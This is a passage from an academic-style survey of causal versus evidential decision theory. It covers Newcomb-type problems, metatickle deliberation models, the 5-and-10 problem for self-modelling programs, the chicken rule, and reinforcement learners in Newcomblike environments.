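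Solomon doesn't claim that risk aversion is rational. Causal decision theorists can adopt Buchak's theory and take the envelope if it is, or dismiss the envelope's appeal as another case of a known mistake if it isn't. His approach also affects the assassin, because with the same attitude to risk, shooting is worth −10 + 20 × 0.7² = −0.2 at her starting point, so she would already slightly prefer to hold fire. Her equilibrium moves from a 60% credence that she will shoot to about 27%.

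Solomon concedes that risk aversion gives no reason to buy Ahmed's coin. He defends indifference to a free coin by arguing that it only exchanges one 50% chance of survival for another. But the first 50% is the man's credence about which city Death is in, and his credence that he will survive without the coin is close to 0.

We can test the diagnosis by replacing the sure $40 in the envelope with a lottery ticket that has a 40% chance of $100 and whose result nobody can predict. For the risk-averse agent, the ticket is worth 0.4² × 100 = 16, while at least one of the boxes is always worth 25 or more, so she refuses the ticket whatever her credences. Yet most of the envelope's appeal remains, since someone who takes a box has only a 5% chance of $100 and a 5% chance of $50. Risk aversion may add to the appeal of the sure $40, but it doesn't seem to be its main source.

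### Two rooms

In *An argument against causal decision theory*, Spencer tries to avoid relying on intuitions about the envelope. An agent must enter one of two rooms. In Room 1 she gets $35, and in Room 2 she faces the Frustrater. Spencer's *Guaranteed Principle* is that a rational agent would rather face a choice with an option she knows would pay a given amount than a situation where she is bound to get less. His reason is that extra options can't hurt someone who will choose well among them. One of the options in Room 2 is a sure $40, so she should enter that room.

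An agent who knows that she follows CDT goes to Room 1. She foresees that in Room 2 she would take one of the boxes and probably find it empty, so entering that room is worth about $7.50 to her. Spencer finds nothing wrong with this precaution, given what she knows about herself. He thinks her mistake is following a theory from which she needs protection. *Frustration and Delay* describes a similar case, in which CDT leads an agent to turn down $1,000 for waiting five minutes before choosing between two boxes.

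Solomon replies that a risk-averse causal decision theorist would take the envelope, and so would enter Room 2. But in his own equilibrium, she has about a 13% chance of leaving with nothing. If she expects to reach that equilibrium and evaluates it with the same risk aversion, entering Room 2 is worth only about 30 to her, so she still prefers the $35. She also can't be certain that she will take the envelope, because the Frustrater would probably have predicted that and put $50 in each box.

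A change in credences during deliberation can answer an objection to CDT only if it changes what CDT recommends. The recommendation changes in the assassin case, which is why Egan's objection fails, but not in the Frustrater case or Ahmed's coin case. Whatever the agent's credences, ordinary CDT ranks one of the boxes above the envelope. It also ranks one of the cities above the coin, because the coin is worth the average of the two cities minus its fee. Further deliberation therefore doesn't answer either objection.

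A causal decision theorist can answer that taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem is also better whatever the agent's credences, and that two-boxers also end up poorer. Spencer and Wells, who are two-boxers themselves, think the cases differ. One-boxers do well because they usually choose in rooms that contain more than a million dollars.

In their variation on the Frustrater, by contrast, everyone chooses in a room with $105. The agent chooses a box by pressing a white or a black button, and $100 is in the box that the predictor expected her not to choose. She gets another $5 for using her right hand, but predictions are correct for 90% of right-handed presses and only 50% of left-handed ones. Whatever the boxes contain, pressing a given button with the right hand pays $5 more. Yet people who use their right hand average $15 and those who use their left average $50, and this gap isn't due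 to a difference in the money available to them.

This difference is real, but a strict causal decision theorist may doubt that it matters, since each left-hander still gives up $5 for nothing. In *Newcomb, Frustrated*, Borchert and Spencer combine the two problems in one case to show how hard it is to justify both taking two boxes and taking the envelope.

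## Can self-observation make evidential and causal decision theory agree?

Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends taking the $40 envelope, because taking it is much better news than taking a box. But EDT also recommends taking only one box in Newcomb's problem, which some of its defenders have thought is the wrong answer. Richard Jeffrey, for a time, and Ellery Eells argued that an agent who follows EDT would take both boxes if it paid enough attention to its own mind.

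### Noticing a craving

Suppose a gene causes a disease and also makes people crave cigarettes, while smoking itself is harmless. Smoking is then a sign of the gene, so EDT may advise against it. According to the *tickle defence*, this advice changes once the smoker examines her own desires. If the gene affects smoking only by producing the craving, and she can tell whether she has the craving, then whether she smokes gives her no further evidence about the gene.

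Some invented numbers show why. In a group of 200 people, 100 have the gene. The craving affects 80% of people with the gene and 20% of the others. Whether or not they have the gene, 75% of people with the craving smoke, compared with 25% of people without it.

| | Smokers who have the gene | Non-smokers who have the gene |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 65 of 100 (65%) | 35 of 100 (35%) |
| People with the craving | 60 of 75 (80%) | 20 of 25 (80%) |
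| People without the craving | 5 of 25 (20%) | 15 of 75 (20%) |

Let smoking be worth 1 and having the gene −10. A woman who hasn't checked for the craving values smoking at 1 − 6.5 = −5.5 and abstaining at −3.5, so by EDT she should abstain. If she finds that she has the craving, smoking is worth −7 and abstaining −8. If she finds that she doesn't, they are worth −1 and −2. Smoking is better by 1 in both cases, so EDT now recommends smoking, as CDT did before she checked. Philosophers say that the craving *screens off* the act from the gene.

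The defence therefore needs conditional credences that change as the agent learns about itself. In *Decision*, Jeffrey uses whether these credences change to identify what an agent believes about causes. If you think smoking causes cancer, your credence in cancer given that you smoke stays the same as you become surer that you will smoke, but it shifts if you think a gene causes both smoking and cancer. The smoker in his version of the gene story starts with a credence of 0.093 that she will get cancer if she continues and 0.025 if she quits. Learning which form of the gene she has would change both credences to 0.2 or both to 0.01.

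### From tickles to metatickles

Newcomb's problem involves no craving. Eells's answer was that a rational agent can always notice something else, namely its own beliefs and desires. He called this knowledge a *metatickle*. Let C be whatever feature of the agent's mind led the predictor to expect a certain choice, and let T be a full description of the agent's beliefs and desires. Khan sets out the argument in steps:

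1. C can influence a rational agent's act A only through its beliefs and desires, so P(A | T and C) = P(A | T and not C).
2. The agent knows T, so P(A | C) = P(A | not C).
3. Probabilistic independence works in both directions, so P(C | A) = P(C | not A).
4. The act is evidence about the boxes only because it is evidence about C, so it is no longer evidence about the boxes.

EDT and CDT then weight the states in the same way, and both recommend taking both boxes.

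According to *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* (1988), this defence assumes that a rational agent's choices depend only on its beliefs, desires and deliberation, and that the agent knows this and is sufficiently aware of all three. The agent needn't believe that its choices always produce the chosen acts. Eells also had to exclude causes that work by changing how the agent decides. Khan says Eells supposed that the agent would think any such influence too weak to matter compared with its upbringing and whatever else made it rational.

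It is less clear which beliefs the agent is supposed to notice. Suppose it starts with credence 0.9 that the million is there if it takes one box and 0.1 if it takes both. Under EDT, these beliefs favour taking one box. Once the agent notices this, its act stops being evidence about the million, so its beliefs now favour taking both boxes and what it noticed is out of date. Huttegger complains that Eells's original argument doesn't explain whether the metatickle consists of the agent's initial beliefs or later ones, or how the agent would get from one to the other. The defence therefore needs an account of how the agent's beliefs change during deliberation.

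### Skyrms's trap

Brian Skyrms supplied one in 1982, but it didn't give the result Eells wanted. Skyrms assumed that the agent leans towards whichever option currently has the higher evidential value. He also assumed that the act becomes weaker evidence about the boxes as the agent grows more certain what it will do, and is no evidence once the agent is certain.

A model from *Decision* shows what happens. Jeffrey treats the agent's choice and the prediction as two independent draws from an urn, which holds an unknown mixture of tickets marked "one box" and "both boxes". An agent with no idea of the mixture learns a lot from its own draw. If it draws "one box", there are probably many such tickets, and the predictor has probably drawn one too. The more the agent already knows about the mixture, the less it learns from a single draw. Jeffrey used this model to describe an agent that comes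 to prefer both boxes after long enough deliberation. But EDT favours one box at the start, so an agent guided by EDT moves through the following states:

| Credence that it will take one box | Credence in the million if it takes one | Credence in the million if it takes both | Evidential advantage of taking one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 332,333 |
| 0.9 | 0.909 | 0.818 | 89,909 |
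| 0.99 | 0.990 | 0.980 | 8,901 |
| 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0 |
| 0.9995 | 0.9995 | 0.9990 | −500 |

The agent grows more confident that it will take one box until it is 99.9% sure. The options then tie, because the million is only 0.001 more likely if it takes one box, and 0.001 × $1,000,000 equals the $1,000 it would give up. If it became any surer, taking both would look better and its confidence in taking one would fall. Skyrms described this agent as nearly certain to take one box "but never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts". It ends up taking both boxes only if it starts out more than 99.9% sure that it will take both.

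The result depends on both where the agent starts and how it updates. If its conditional credences stayed at 0.9 and 0.1, it would become certain of taking one box. It doesn't reliably reach CDT's answer in either case.

Eells replied in 1984 with his own model of deliberation. As Sobel describes it, the agent goes through a similar loop until nothing changes. Eells added that agents may feel an urgency to act, which makes them avoid indecision late in deliberation. Huttegger objects that urgency isn't part of the agent's preferences about the boxes, so Eells has arguably produced a new decision theory instead of defending EDT. He also doubts that urgency would lead the agent to take both boxes. An agent in a hurry that is already 99.9% sure of taking one box seems more likely to take one than both.

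### Letting the correlation fade by itself

Huttegger's own solution is to change Skyrms's other assumption. Skyrms had tied the loss of correlation to the agent's certainty about its act. But the metatickle is knowledge of one's beliefs and desires, and a person can know these thoroughly while still being torn between two options. Huttegger therefore lets the correlation fade as deliberation continues, however undecided the agent is. At each stage:

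1. The agent calculates the evidential value of each option from its current conditional credences.
2. It becomes more confident that it will take whichever option looks better.
3. It learns more about its own beliefs and desires, so its act would now give it less new information about the prediction. Its two conditional credences in the million move closer together.

Once the two credences are equal, they stay equal.

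Suppose the prizes are smaller, with 10 or nothing in the opaque box and 1 in the transparent box. Taking one box is then better only while the gap between the conditional credences is more than 0.1. Suppose also that the gap halves at each stage and the agent revises its act credence by the Darwin rule, which multiplies the credence in each option by that option's value divided by the average value.

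| Stage | Credence in the prize if it takes one | Credence in the prize if it takes both | Value of one | Value of both | Credence that it will take both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 7 | 4 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 6 | 5 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.525 | 0.475 | 5.25 | 5.75 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 5.00 | 6.00 | 0.21 |
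| 20 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 5.00 | 6.00 | 0.62 |
| 30 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 5.00 | 6.00 | 0.91 |

At first the agent leans strongly towards taking one box, as in Skyrms's model. At stage 3 the options tie. Skyrms's agent would stop there, because its conditional credences change only when its act credence does. Huttegger's agent keeps learning, because its act is still evidence about the prize. After learning a little more, it finds that taking both boxes looks better, and it becomes steadily more confident that it will take both.

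The final credence of 0.5 that the prize is there comes from the symmetrical starting figures. Huttegger also describes a version in which the two conditional credences vary separately, and the agent ends up certain that it will take both boxes and that the opaque one is empty. He puts little weight on any particular final belief about the money. He shows that every process of this general kind ends with the agent taking both boxes, unless it starts at one of a few extreme points.

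### Beliefs that matter after the correlation has gone

Removing the correlation is enough to make the two theories agree in Newcomb's problem because taking both boxes is better whether or not the million is there. Sobel argues that Eells's defence fails in other cases even if deliberation always removes the correlation. His example is the woman at the cinema who is nearly sure that there is no popcorn, but thinks she will go for some only if a subliminal advertisement has told her that there is.

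By EDT, going is worth almost 10, since it would be a nearly certain sign of popcorn, and staying is worth about 0. She therefore leans towards going, takes this as a sign that there is popcorn, and leans further. By the end she is nearly sure that there is popcorn whatever she does. Her act is then no longer evidence, and given her new beliefs, going is the better choice under both theories. But she has received no news from the lobby, and an agent who had followed CDT from the start would have stayed in her seat. It seems she shouldn't have treated her inclination as evidence of popcorn, because it came from a calculation and not from the advertisement. But then self-observation has to reveal where an inclination came from, as well as that she has it.

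### Khan's plane of indifference

Khan shows that Death in Damascus causes similar trouble for Huttegger's model. She uses the original payoffs (10 for survival, minus 1 for the journey), but her Death is right 99% of the time instead of 90%. Let s be the man's credence that Death goes to Aleppo if he stays in Damascus, and f his credence that Death goes to Aleppo if he flees there. Then:

- V(stay) = 10s
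- V(flee) = 9(1 − f) − f = 9 − 10f

The options tie whenever s + f = 0.9. If the sum is higher, EDT favours staying, and if it is lower, EDT favours fleeing. Khan pictures the man's state of mind as a point in a cube, with s, f and his credence that he will flee as its three dimensions. She calls the flat surface where s + f = 0.9 the *plane of indifference*.

In Huttegger's model, s and f move together until they are equal. They start at 0.01 and 0.99, and the model doesn't specify where they should meet:

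| How the correlation fades | Final value of s and f | Value of staying | Value of fleeing | The man ends up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both move to their average | 0.5 | 5 | 4 | Staying |
| s rises to meet f | 0.99 | 9.9 | −0.9 | Staying |
| f falls to meet s | 0.01 | 0.1 | 8.9 | Fleeing |

Khan thinks moving to the average is the most plausible route, because both starting credences reflect Death's reliability and neither deserves more trust. This route keeps the sum of s and f constant, so it never crosses the plane of indifference, and the man's starting credences determine what he does. Small differences in them can change his choice. If Death were right about 95% of people who stay and 80% of those who flee, s and f would start at 0.05 and 0.8 and meet at 0.425. Fleeing would then be worth 4.75 and staying 4.25, so he would flee.

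In Newcomb's problem, the options tie when the *difference* between the conditional credences is 0.001, or 0.1 with the smaller prizes. Any process that reduces this difference to zero has to pass through that value, whichever credence moves and however fast, so the details of the metatickle don't matter there. Khan proves that the same contrast holds for every choice with either of these two payoff structures.

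Khan tests whether the theories agree in Damascus by comparing the evidential deliberator with a causal one, who she says ends with credence 0.474 that he will flee. Her payoffs and Death's 99% accuracy give 0.449. (The figure 0.474 is 9/19, which would be correct if Death were never wrong and dying in Aleppo were worth 0 instead of −1.) Her argument works with either number. To end with the same credence as the causal deliberator, the evidential deliberator would have to reach s = f = 0.45 at the moment his credence in fleeing had that value. On the averaging route, this happens only if he starts with that credence and s + f = 0.9. Other routes need the two processes to run at precisely matched speeds. Khan reasonably calls this kind of reconciliation forced.

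The disagreement about what to do is smaller than these credences suggest. As Khan acknowledges, a causal deliberator at equilibrium regards both cities as equally good, and Joyce would let him go to either. So when the evidential deliberator stays in Damascus, he does something Joyce's theory permits. The two theories disagree about whether he could equally well have fled.

### Hidden motives

Huttegger thinks deliberation sometimes fails to remove the correlation. An agent may repeat the same reasoning without learning anything, or may believe that the predictor knows more than the agent does about how the agent decides. He says that an agent acts with *integrity* if its choice depends only on its credences, its utilities and a decision rule it accepts. He limits his claim that evidential and causal decision theory agree in Newcomb's problem to agents who regard themselves as acting with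 integrity.

For the two theories to agree in the standard Newcomb problem, self-observation must make the correlation between choice and prediction very weak, though it needn't remove it completely. If the million were still 0.002 more probable given one-boxing than given two-boxing, evidential decision theory would favor one-boxing by $1,000. An agent would need to be extraordinarily sure of its self-knowledge to rule out a difference that small. With prizes of 10 and 1, even a difference fifty times as large wouldn't make one-boxing better.

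David Lewis accepted that a fully rational agent with complete self-knowledge would never face a Newcomb problem. But he thought decision theory should also advise people whose choices have other influences, or who can't tell how strong their own desires are. For example, a smoker who doesn't know whether she has the craving is still in the first row of the table above, where EDT advises her to abstain and CDT advises her to smoke.

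Huttegger replies that he is comparing the best versions of the two theories, and that CDT is demanding too, because the agent must weigh every relevant causal relationship. He also borrows the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's point that it is hard to see how people could act on beliefs they had no access to. This access needn't be conscious, because beliefs about one's beliefs can be unconscious too.

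This is a fair defence of studying ideal agents, but it doesn't answer Lewis's objection for agents who aren't ideal. Under CDT, the smoker should smoke whatever her credence that she has the gene, so she doesn't have to examine her motives. Huttegger answers that a causal decision theorist with hidden motives is also in an awkward position, because even if she chooses correctly, she believes that something other than her reasons is influencing her choice.

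### Predictors who finish the thought first

A predictor might know more than the agent without detecting any hidden motive, because it could follow or simulate the agent's whole deliberation and learn the outcome before the agent does. This challenges the assumption that the correlation can fade while the agent is undecided.

Suppose the agent's act is no longer evidence about the million. Let x be its credence that it will take both boxes and m its credence that the million is there, which is now the same for either option. The predictor is right if the agent takes both and the box is empty, or takes one and the million is there, so the agent's credence that the predictor is right must be

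x(1 − m) + (1 − x)m

This is never more than the larger of x and 1 − x. At x = 0.5 it is 0.5, whatever m is. An evenly undecided agent whose act is no evidence about the boxes must therefore think the predictor has only an even chance of being right about this choice. If it still believes the predictor is 90% accurate, its two conditional credences must differ by 0.8.

An agent that trusts such a predictor can lose the correlation only when it is at least 90% sure what it will do. This is close to Skyrms's assumption and leads to the same trap. To get from leaning towards one box to leaning towards both, the agent has to pass through a point where it thinks the two choices are equally likely. The correlation is strong at that point, so EDT favours one box again.

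Huttegger could treat this as one of his exceptions, since the predictor knows something about the agent's choice that the agent doesn't. But the agent needn't lack integrity. It may be acting only on its beliefs, its desires and a rule it accepts, and not have finished thinking. His model works better for a predictor who relies on traits the agent can discover before it decides, as the smoker can discover her craving.

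## What can a computer program know about its own choice?

A predictor with a copy of a computer program's code can easily follow the program's whole deliberation by running the code. The program may also have a copy of its own code, and can then try to prove what it will do. Such a proof can lead it to make an obviously bad choice.

### Five dollars or ten

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe a program that can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and wants as much money as possible. It knows its own code and the code of its surroundings, which simply pay out whichever bill it takes. It searches for proofs of statements of this form:

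"If I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y."

If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. One would expect it to take the $10, since x ought to be 5 and y ought to be 10.

The trouble is that in formal logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. So if the program takes the $5, the statement "if it takes the $10, it gets nothing" is true, and so is "if it takes the $10, it gets a million." A program that could prove it would take the $5 could therefore prove that taking the $10 leads to any outcome at all.

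Löb's theorem, from 1955, shows how the program can get into this position. According to the theorem, if a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. Let P be "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0".

1. Suppose P is provable. If the program searches for long enough, it finds the proof and takes the $5, because 5 is greater than 0.
2. It then gets $5, so the first half of P is true. It doesn't take the $10, so the second half is true as well.
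3. So if P is provable, P is true. The program's formal system can prove this by going through steps 1 and 2.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove P. The program finds the proof and takes the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof, although every step is valid. The program can't correct the error by thinking longer. It would have done better with less time, because it takes the $10 if it stops searching before it finds the proof.

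One could make the program look for short proofs first and act on the first one that compares the two bills. It then takes the $10, because the honest proof is very short. But if the surroundings do the same thing in a more complicated way, the honest proof gets longer, and the program may find the spurious one first.

A causal decision theorist will say that the program misinterprets "if". Someone who says "if I took the $10, I would get $10" is imagining taking it in the same surroundings, whatever she actually does. But a programmer who wants to use the theorist's "if" has to specify which part of the world is the agent's choice and what stays fixed when that choice varies. Demski and Garrabrant point out that people do this without noticing when they describe a problem from outside. Specifying these things is harder for a program that is part of the world it reasons about, especially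 if the world also contains copies of it.

### Playing chicken with the universe

Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, presents a remedy that he worked out with Vladimir Nesov. (UDT is updateless decision theory.) The agent has a halting oracle, an imaginary device that always knows whether a given program will eventually stop. By asking whether a search for a proof would stop, the agent can learn whether a statement is provable. It then follows three rules:

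1. If the formal system proves that you won't take some act, take that act at once.
2. Otherwise, find a provable payoff for each act.
3. Take the act with the highest payoff.

The first is called the chicken rule. Suppose the formal system is sound, meaning it proves only truths. It can't prove that the agent won't take the $10, because the agent would then take it, making the theorem false. It also can't prove that the agent will take the $10, since that would imply that the agent won't take the $5, which it can't prove for the same reason. So the agent never learns its choice in advance, and it can't get a spurious proof by first ruling out an act.

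In Slepnev's version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor fills the boxes according to the output of the agent's own program. The system can prove that taking one box yields $1,000,000 and taking both yields $1,000. If it could also prove that taking one box yields $42, the two payoffs would contradict, so it could prove that the agent won't take one box, which the chicken rule excludes. The agent compares $1,000,000 with $1,000 and takes one box.

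We can prove this from outside the system by assuming that the system is sound. The agent can't follow our proof, because the system can't prove its own soundness. The agent resembles Bob, the rebel who defies any prediction he sees, but it never has to defy one, because the fact that it would do so ensures that no proof of its choice exists.

### Is the ignorance necessary?

Benson-Tilsen (2014) explains in *UDT with Known Search Order* why search order matters. Suppose an agent without the chicken rule tests possible payoffs for each act in a fixed order and records the first one it can prove. It starts with $0 for taking the $10 and with $5 for taking the $5. If it were provable that the agent won't take the $10, every payoff for taking the $10 would be provable, so the agent would record $0 for that act and take the $5. So if it is provable that the agent won't take the $10, it won't.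 By Löb's theorem, it is then provable that the agent won't take the $10, and the agent takes the $5.

Now suppose the agent tests the highest possible payoff first. If there were a proof that the agent won't take the $10, the agent would record the highest payoff for taking it, and so would take it. A sound system therefore contains no such proof. Benson-Tilsen shows that, for agents of this kind, testing the highest payoff first for every act is the only order that guarantees the best choice whatever the true payoffs are. He regards this as a form of playing chicken, though the agent no longer needs a separate rule for it.

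*A simple approach to 5-and-10*, a 2018 post, removes the rule in another way. Its agent collects every provable account of how its payoff depends on its act, then takes the act with the highest payoff in any of these accounts. The true account is among them, so the agent could take the $5 only if another account gave at least $10 for taking it. But the agent would then get only $5, which would make a provable account false. This agent can't prove what it will do either. It also needs an oracle, since it has to find *all* the proofs. Slepnev replied that nobody knows whether the problem comes back if the search covers only proofs up to some maximum length.

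Provability logic, the logic of statements about what is provable, removes the oracle as well. *From halting oracles to modal logic* explains the method with a simple agent, which we can adapt to the two bills. Let T be "the agent takes the $10" and G be "the agent gets $10". The agent takes the $10 if it can prove that T implies G, and the surroundings make G true exactly when T is. Thus

T is true if and only if "T implies G" is provable,

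and because G is equivalent to T, this becomes

T is true if and only if "T implies T" is provable.

"T implies T" is trivially provable, so the agent takes the $10. T is a fixed point, a sentence equivalent to a claim about what can be proved about itself. Equivalences of this kind are guaranteed to have a solution in provability logic as long as the agent's act depends only on what is provable, and an ordinary computer can calculate that solution.

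This argument can also be made within the formal system, so the system proves that the agent will take the $10. It can then also prove the spurious claim that taking the $5 would yield $10. This does no harm, because the agent checks the better act first and has already chosen it. So a program can choose well even if its choice is provable in advance, as long as the proof depends on the act's real advantages.

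### Objections to the chicken rule

Benson-Tilsen has reservations about the rule, though he proves that no other rule will work for his agents. An agent that uses it seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge. It is also unclear whether the agent would keep the rule if it could rewrite its code. And the rule is hard to extend to agents that use probabilities. The obvious analogue is to take any act that has probability 0, but in one framework for such agents this may give the act only an infinitesimal probability.

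The chicken rule can also distort what the agent expects from an act. Suppose the $10 bill is genuine unless there is a proof that the agent won't take it, in which case it is worthless. There is no such proof, so the agent would get $10 by taking the bill. But when the agent reasons about taking it, it may find that only the chicken rule could make it do that. The rule applies only if the proof exists, so the agent concludes that the bill would be worthless and takes the $5.

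Demski and Garrabrant give two reasons why a little doubt often can't replace the rule, even though a program can't be certain that its hardware works and so no act has to have probability 0. First, a program that is 95% sure of facing the original problem can still go wrong within that 95%. Second, hardware failures are a poor guide to ordinary choices. A robot may believe that it would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits and made it insane, in which case other things would go badly too. If it always turns left for this reason, it learns nothing about what is on the right. Jeffrey's ratifiability test has the same weakness when the cause of an agent's slip is itself evidence about the world.

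### When programs learn from experience

Most programs can't prove what their actions would lead to and must generalise from what has happened before. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* shows that the five-and-ten problem can return in this setting. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. It works like a market in which traders bet on the statements and the prices serve as probabilities.

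Suppose one rich trader bets that the agent will get nothing if it takes the $10. The bet is conditional, so it is void if the agent takes the $5. The agent trusts the market and takes the $5, the trader loses nothing, and the same thing happens in the next round. The false belief survives because the agent never tests it. (A reply to the post points out that this example goes away if proved statements get probability 1. The difficulty remains where the agent has no proofs.)

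The usual remedy is exploration, in which the agent takes each act at random with a small probability. It then discovers that the $10 bill is worth $10 and takes it nearly every time. But some acts are too dangerous to try even once. Exploring can also give misleading results when someone predicts what the agent will do.

Suppose the agent keeps the bill it takes and also receives $100 times the probability a predictor assigned to it taking the $5 bill. The predictor knows the agent's habits but not when it will explore.

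| Habit | Reward for the usual act | Reward when it explores the other act |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the $5 99% of the time | 5 + 99 = 104 | 10 + 99 = 109 |
| Takes the $10 99% of the time | 10 + 1 = 11 | 5 + 1 = 6 |

Whatever the agent usually does, it finds that taking the $10 pays $5 more, so it learns to take the $10 and ends up with $11 instead of $104. The agent chooses by conditional expectations, as EDT recommends, but exploring has removed the correlation between its act and the prediction. It therefore learns the choice that CDT would recommend.

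Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the difference with a security guard whose interviewer can read the guard's code. The interviewer might not foresee a single random theft, and the guard might profit from it, but the interviewer wouldn't hire a guard with a habit of stealing.

### Is this the crowding-out thesis?

The chicken rule keeps an agent from fully believing anything that rules out one of its options, as Levi requires of a deliberator. The motives also overlap, since Levi wants a theory of choice to have more than one option to apply to, and the programmers want every option to have a meaningful payoff.

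But Levi describes what it takes to be deliberating, while the chicken rule is a safeguard that a designer may leave out. The agent from provability logic has no such rule, and its formal system proves that it will take the $10. Its choice is certain but still depends on its reasons, like that of Hieronymi's woman, whose certainty that she will marry rests on the same reasons that make marrying a good idea.

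The programmers also don't rely on the strong thesis, which rules out any credence in one's options. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that an agent could explore by taking a different act whenever it becomes too sure of what it will do. Such an agent needs credences about its own acts to know when to explore.

### Predictions that make themselves true

*On decision-prediction fixed points* suggests that predicting an act and deciding on it are the same for a program that models itself well enough. A good enough model of its own reasoning reproduces the decision, and once the program has decided, it can predict what it will do. There may be several predictions that would each come true if the program adopted it, much as a person's confidence that she can improve can help her improve. The post concludes that the program's real choice is which of these predictions to adopt.

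This is close to Velleman's view that a decision is a self-fulfilling belief, but the five-and-ten problem shows that a self-fulfilling belief can be a bad decision. A program that predicts "I will take the $5, because the $10 would get me nothing" then takes the $5, so it does what it predicted, but it could have had $10. To pick the best self-fulfilling prediction, the program has to compare what would happen under each, and it already got that comparison wrong.

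In the comments, the post's author argues that an agent with perfect knowledge of its act couldn't make such comparisons, because supposing a different act would lead to a contradiction. Another commenter replies that someone who knows exactly what a chess program will do can still ask what would happen if it made another move. The reply is convincing for chess, where we know how to change the move and keep the rest of the game fixed, but it doesn't show how to do this for a program with copies or predictors.

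### Rewards that depend on the policy

In reinforcement learning, a program tries different acts and gradually learns to choose those that have brought high rewards. The usual theory assumes that rewards depend on what the program does, not on how likely it was to do it. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) drops this assumption. Its example is a self-driving car. If the car drives carefully on randomly chosen days, other drivers can't tell which days those are, and careful driving looks good. Once everyone knows that such cars always drive carefully, people cut in front of them and journeys take longer.

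In a *Newcomblike decision process*, the reward may depend on the program's policy, which is its probability of taking each act, as well as on the act itself. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the opaque box holds 10 if the predictor expects one-boxing and the other box always holds 5. A program that takes one box with probability p finds 10 in the opaque box with the same probability. On average:

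- taking one box pays 10p
- taking both boxes pays 10p + 5
- following the policy pays p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p

The best policy is to take one box every time, which pays 10. But at every p, the program finds that taking both boxes pays 5 more. A program that learns the value of each act and keeps exploring therefore moves towards taking both boxes, and ends up with 5.

Bell and colleagues proved that if such a program's value estimates become accurate and it comes to take only the acts it values most, it can settle only on a ratifiable policy, one under which no other act would bring a higher reward. They also proved that a ratifiable policy always exists if small changes in the policy have only small effects on the rewards and on what happens next. A program that explores too little need not settle on a ratifiable policy. For example, it can keep taking one box indefinitely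 if it never tries taking both. The same lack of exploration kept the logical inductor at $5, but here it would preserve the better habit.

A program may not reach a ratifiable policy even when one exists. In a version of Death in Damascus where survival earns a reward of 10 and fleeing has no penalty, choosing each city half the time is the only ratifiable policy and also the best one. The common ε-greedy learner takes whichever act currently looks best except when it explores. It never divides its choices evenly, so it can't settle on this policy and keeps switching, like the hasty man who jumps too far after each calculation.

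Softmax learners do better, because they choose each act with a probability that rises smoothly with its estimated value. Bell and colleagues tested them on a version in which dying in Aleppo still pays 5. Fleeing pays 10 − 5a and staying pays 10a, where a is the probability of fleeing, so the two tie at a = 2/3. The learners reliably reached this probability as long as their choices became less random slowly enough.

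Even softmax learners can fail. Bell and colleagues constructed a problem with three acts where the only ratifiable policy is to choose evenly among them, but learning drives the program away from it. They proved that certain learners, including softmax learners that gradually become less random, almost surely never settle on any policy in this problem. They suspected, but did not prove, that the same happens in rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who copies the learner's probabilities, when a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. In their simulations of this game, the learners kept swinging between moves, and with ε-greedy learners the swings also grew longer.

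### Choosing a policy instead of an act

The programs fail in these ways because they estimate the value of acts, while their rewards depend on policies. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that compares policies directly. An infra-Bayesian agent can leave some questions open without assigning them probabilities. It judges each policy by its expected value in the worst case the agent considers possible.

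In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds $1 and the opaque box holds $10 or nothing. The predictor reads the agent's policy. If its accuracy is α and the agent takes one box with probability p, it predicts one-boxing with probability p(2α − 1) + (1 − α). The agent's average reward is then

10 × [p(2α − 1) + (1 − α)] + (1 − p)

which rises with p when α is above 0.55 and falls when it is below.

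| Accuracy of the predictor | Always take one box | Always take both |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 6 |
| 0.55 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 2 |
| 1 | 10 | 1 |

In simulations averaged over 1,000 rounds, the agent consistently chose the best policy. Aryal and colleagues say their approach also finds the best policy in Death in Damascus, where the agent has to randomise.

However, the agent didn't learn to take one box. Aryal and colleagues gave it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing left to find out. Its worst case was therefore the same as its expected value, and any agent that ranked policies by expected value would have made the same choice.

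Their agent did learn in a separate experiment without a predictor, where the more rewarding of two acts might carry a small risk of losing 1,000. When nearly all the worlds were dangerous, its median shortfall from the best possible result was 9.6, against about 610 for a Bayesian agent that wrongly started out 99% confident that it was safe. When nearly all were safe, it fell 39.6 short because of its caution, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with accurate expectations.

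Aryal and colleagues present their Newcomb result as an advantage over causal decision theory (CDT). But their predictor reads the policy after the agent has selected it, and CDT also favours one-boxing when the choice can still influence a sufficiently accurate prediction.
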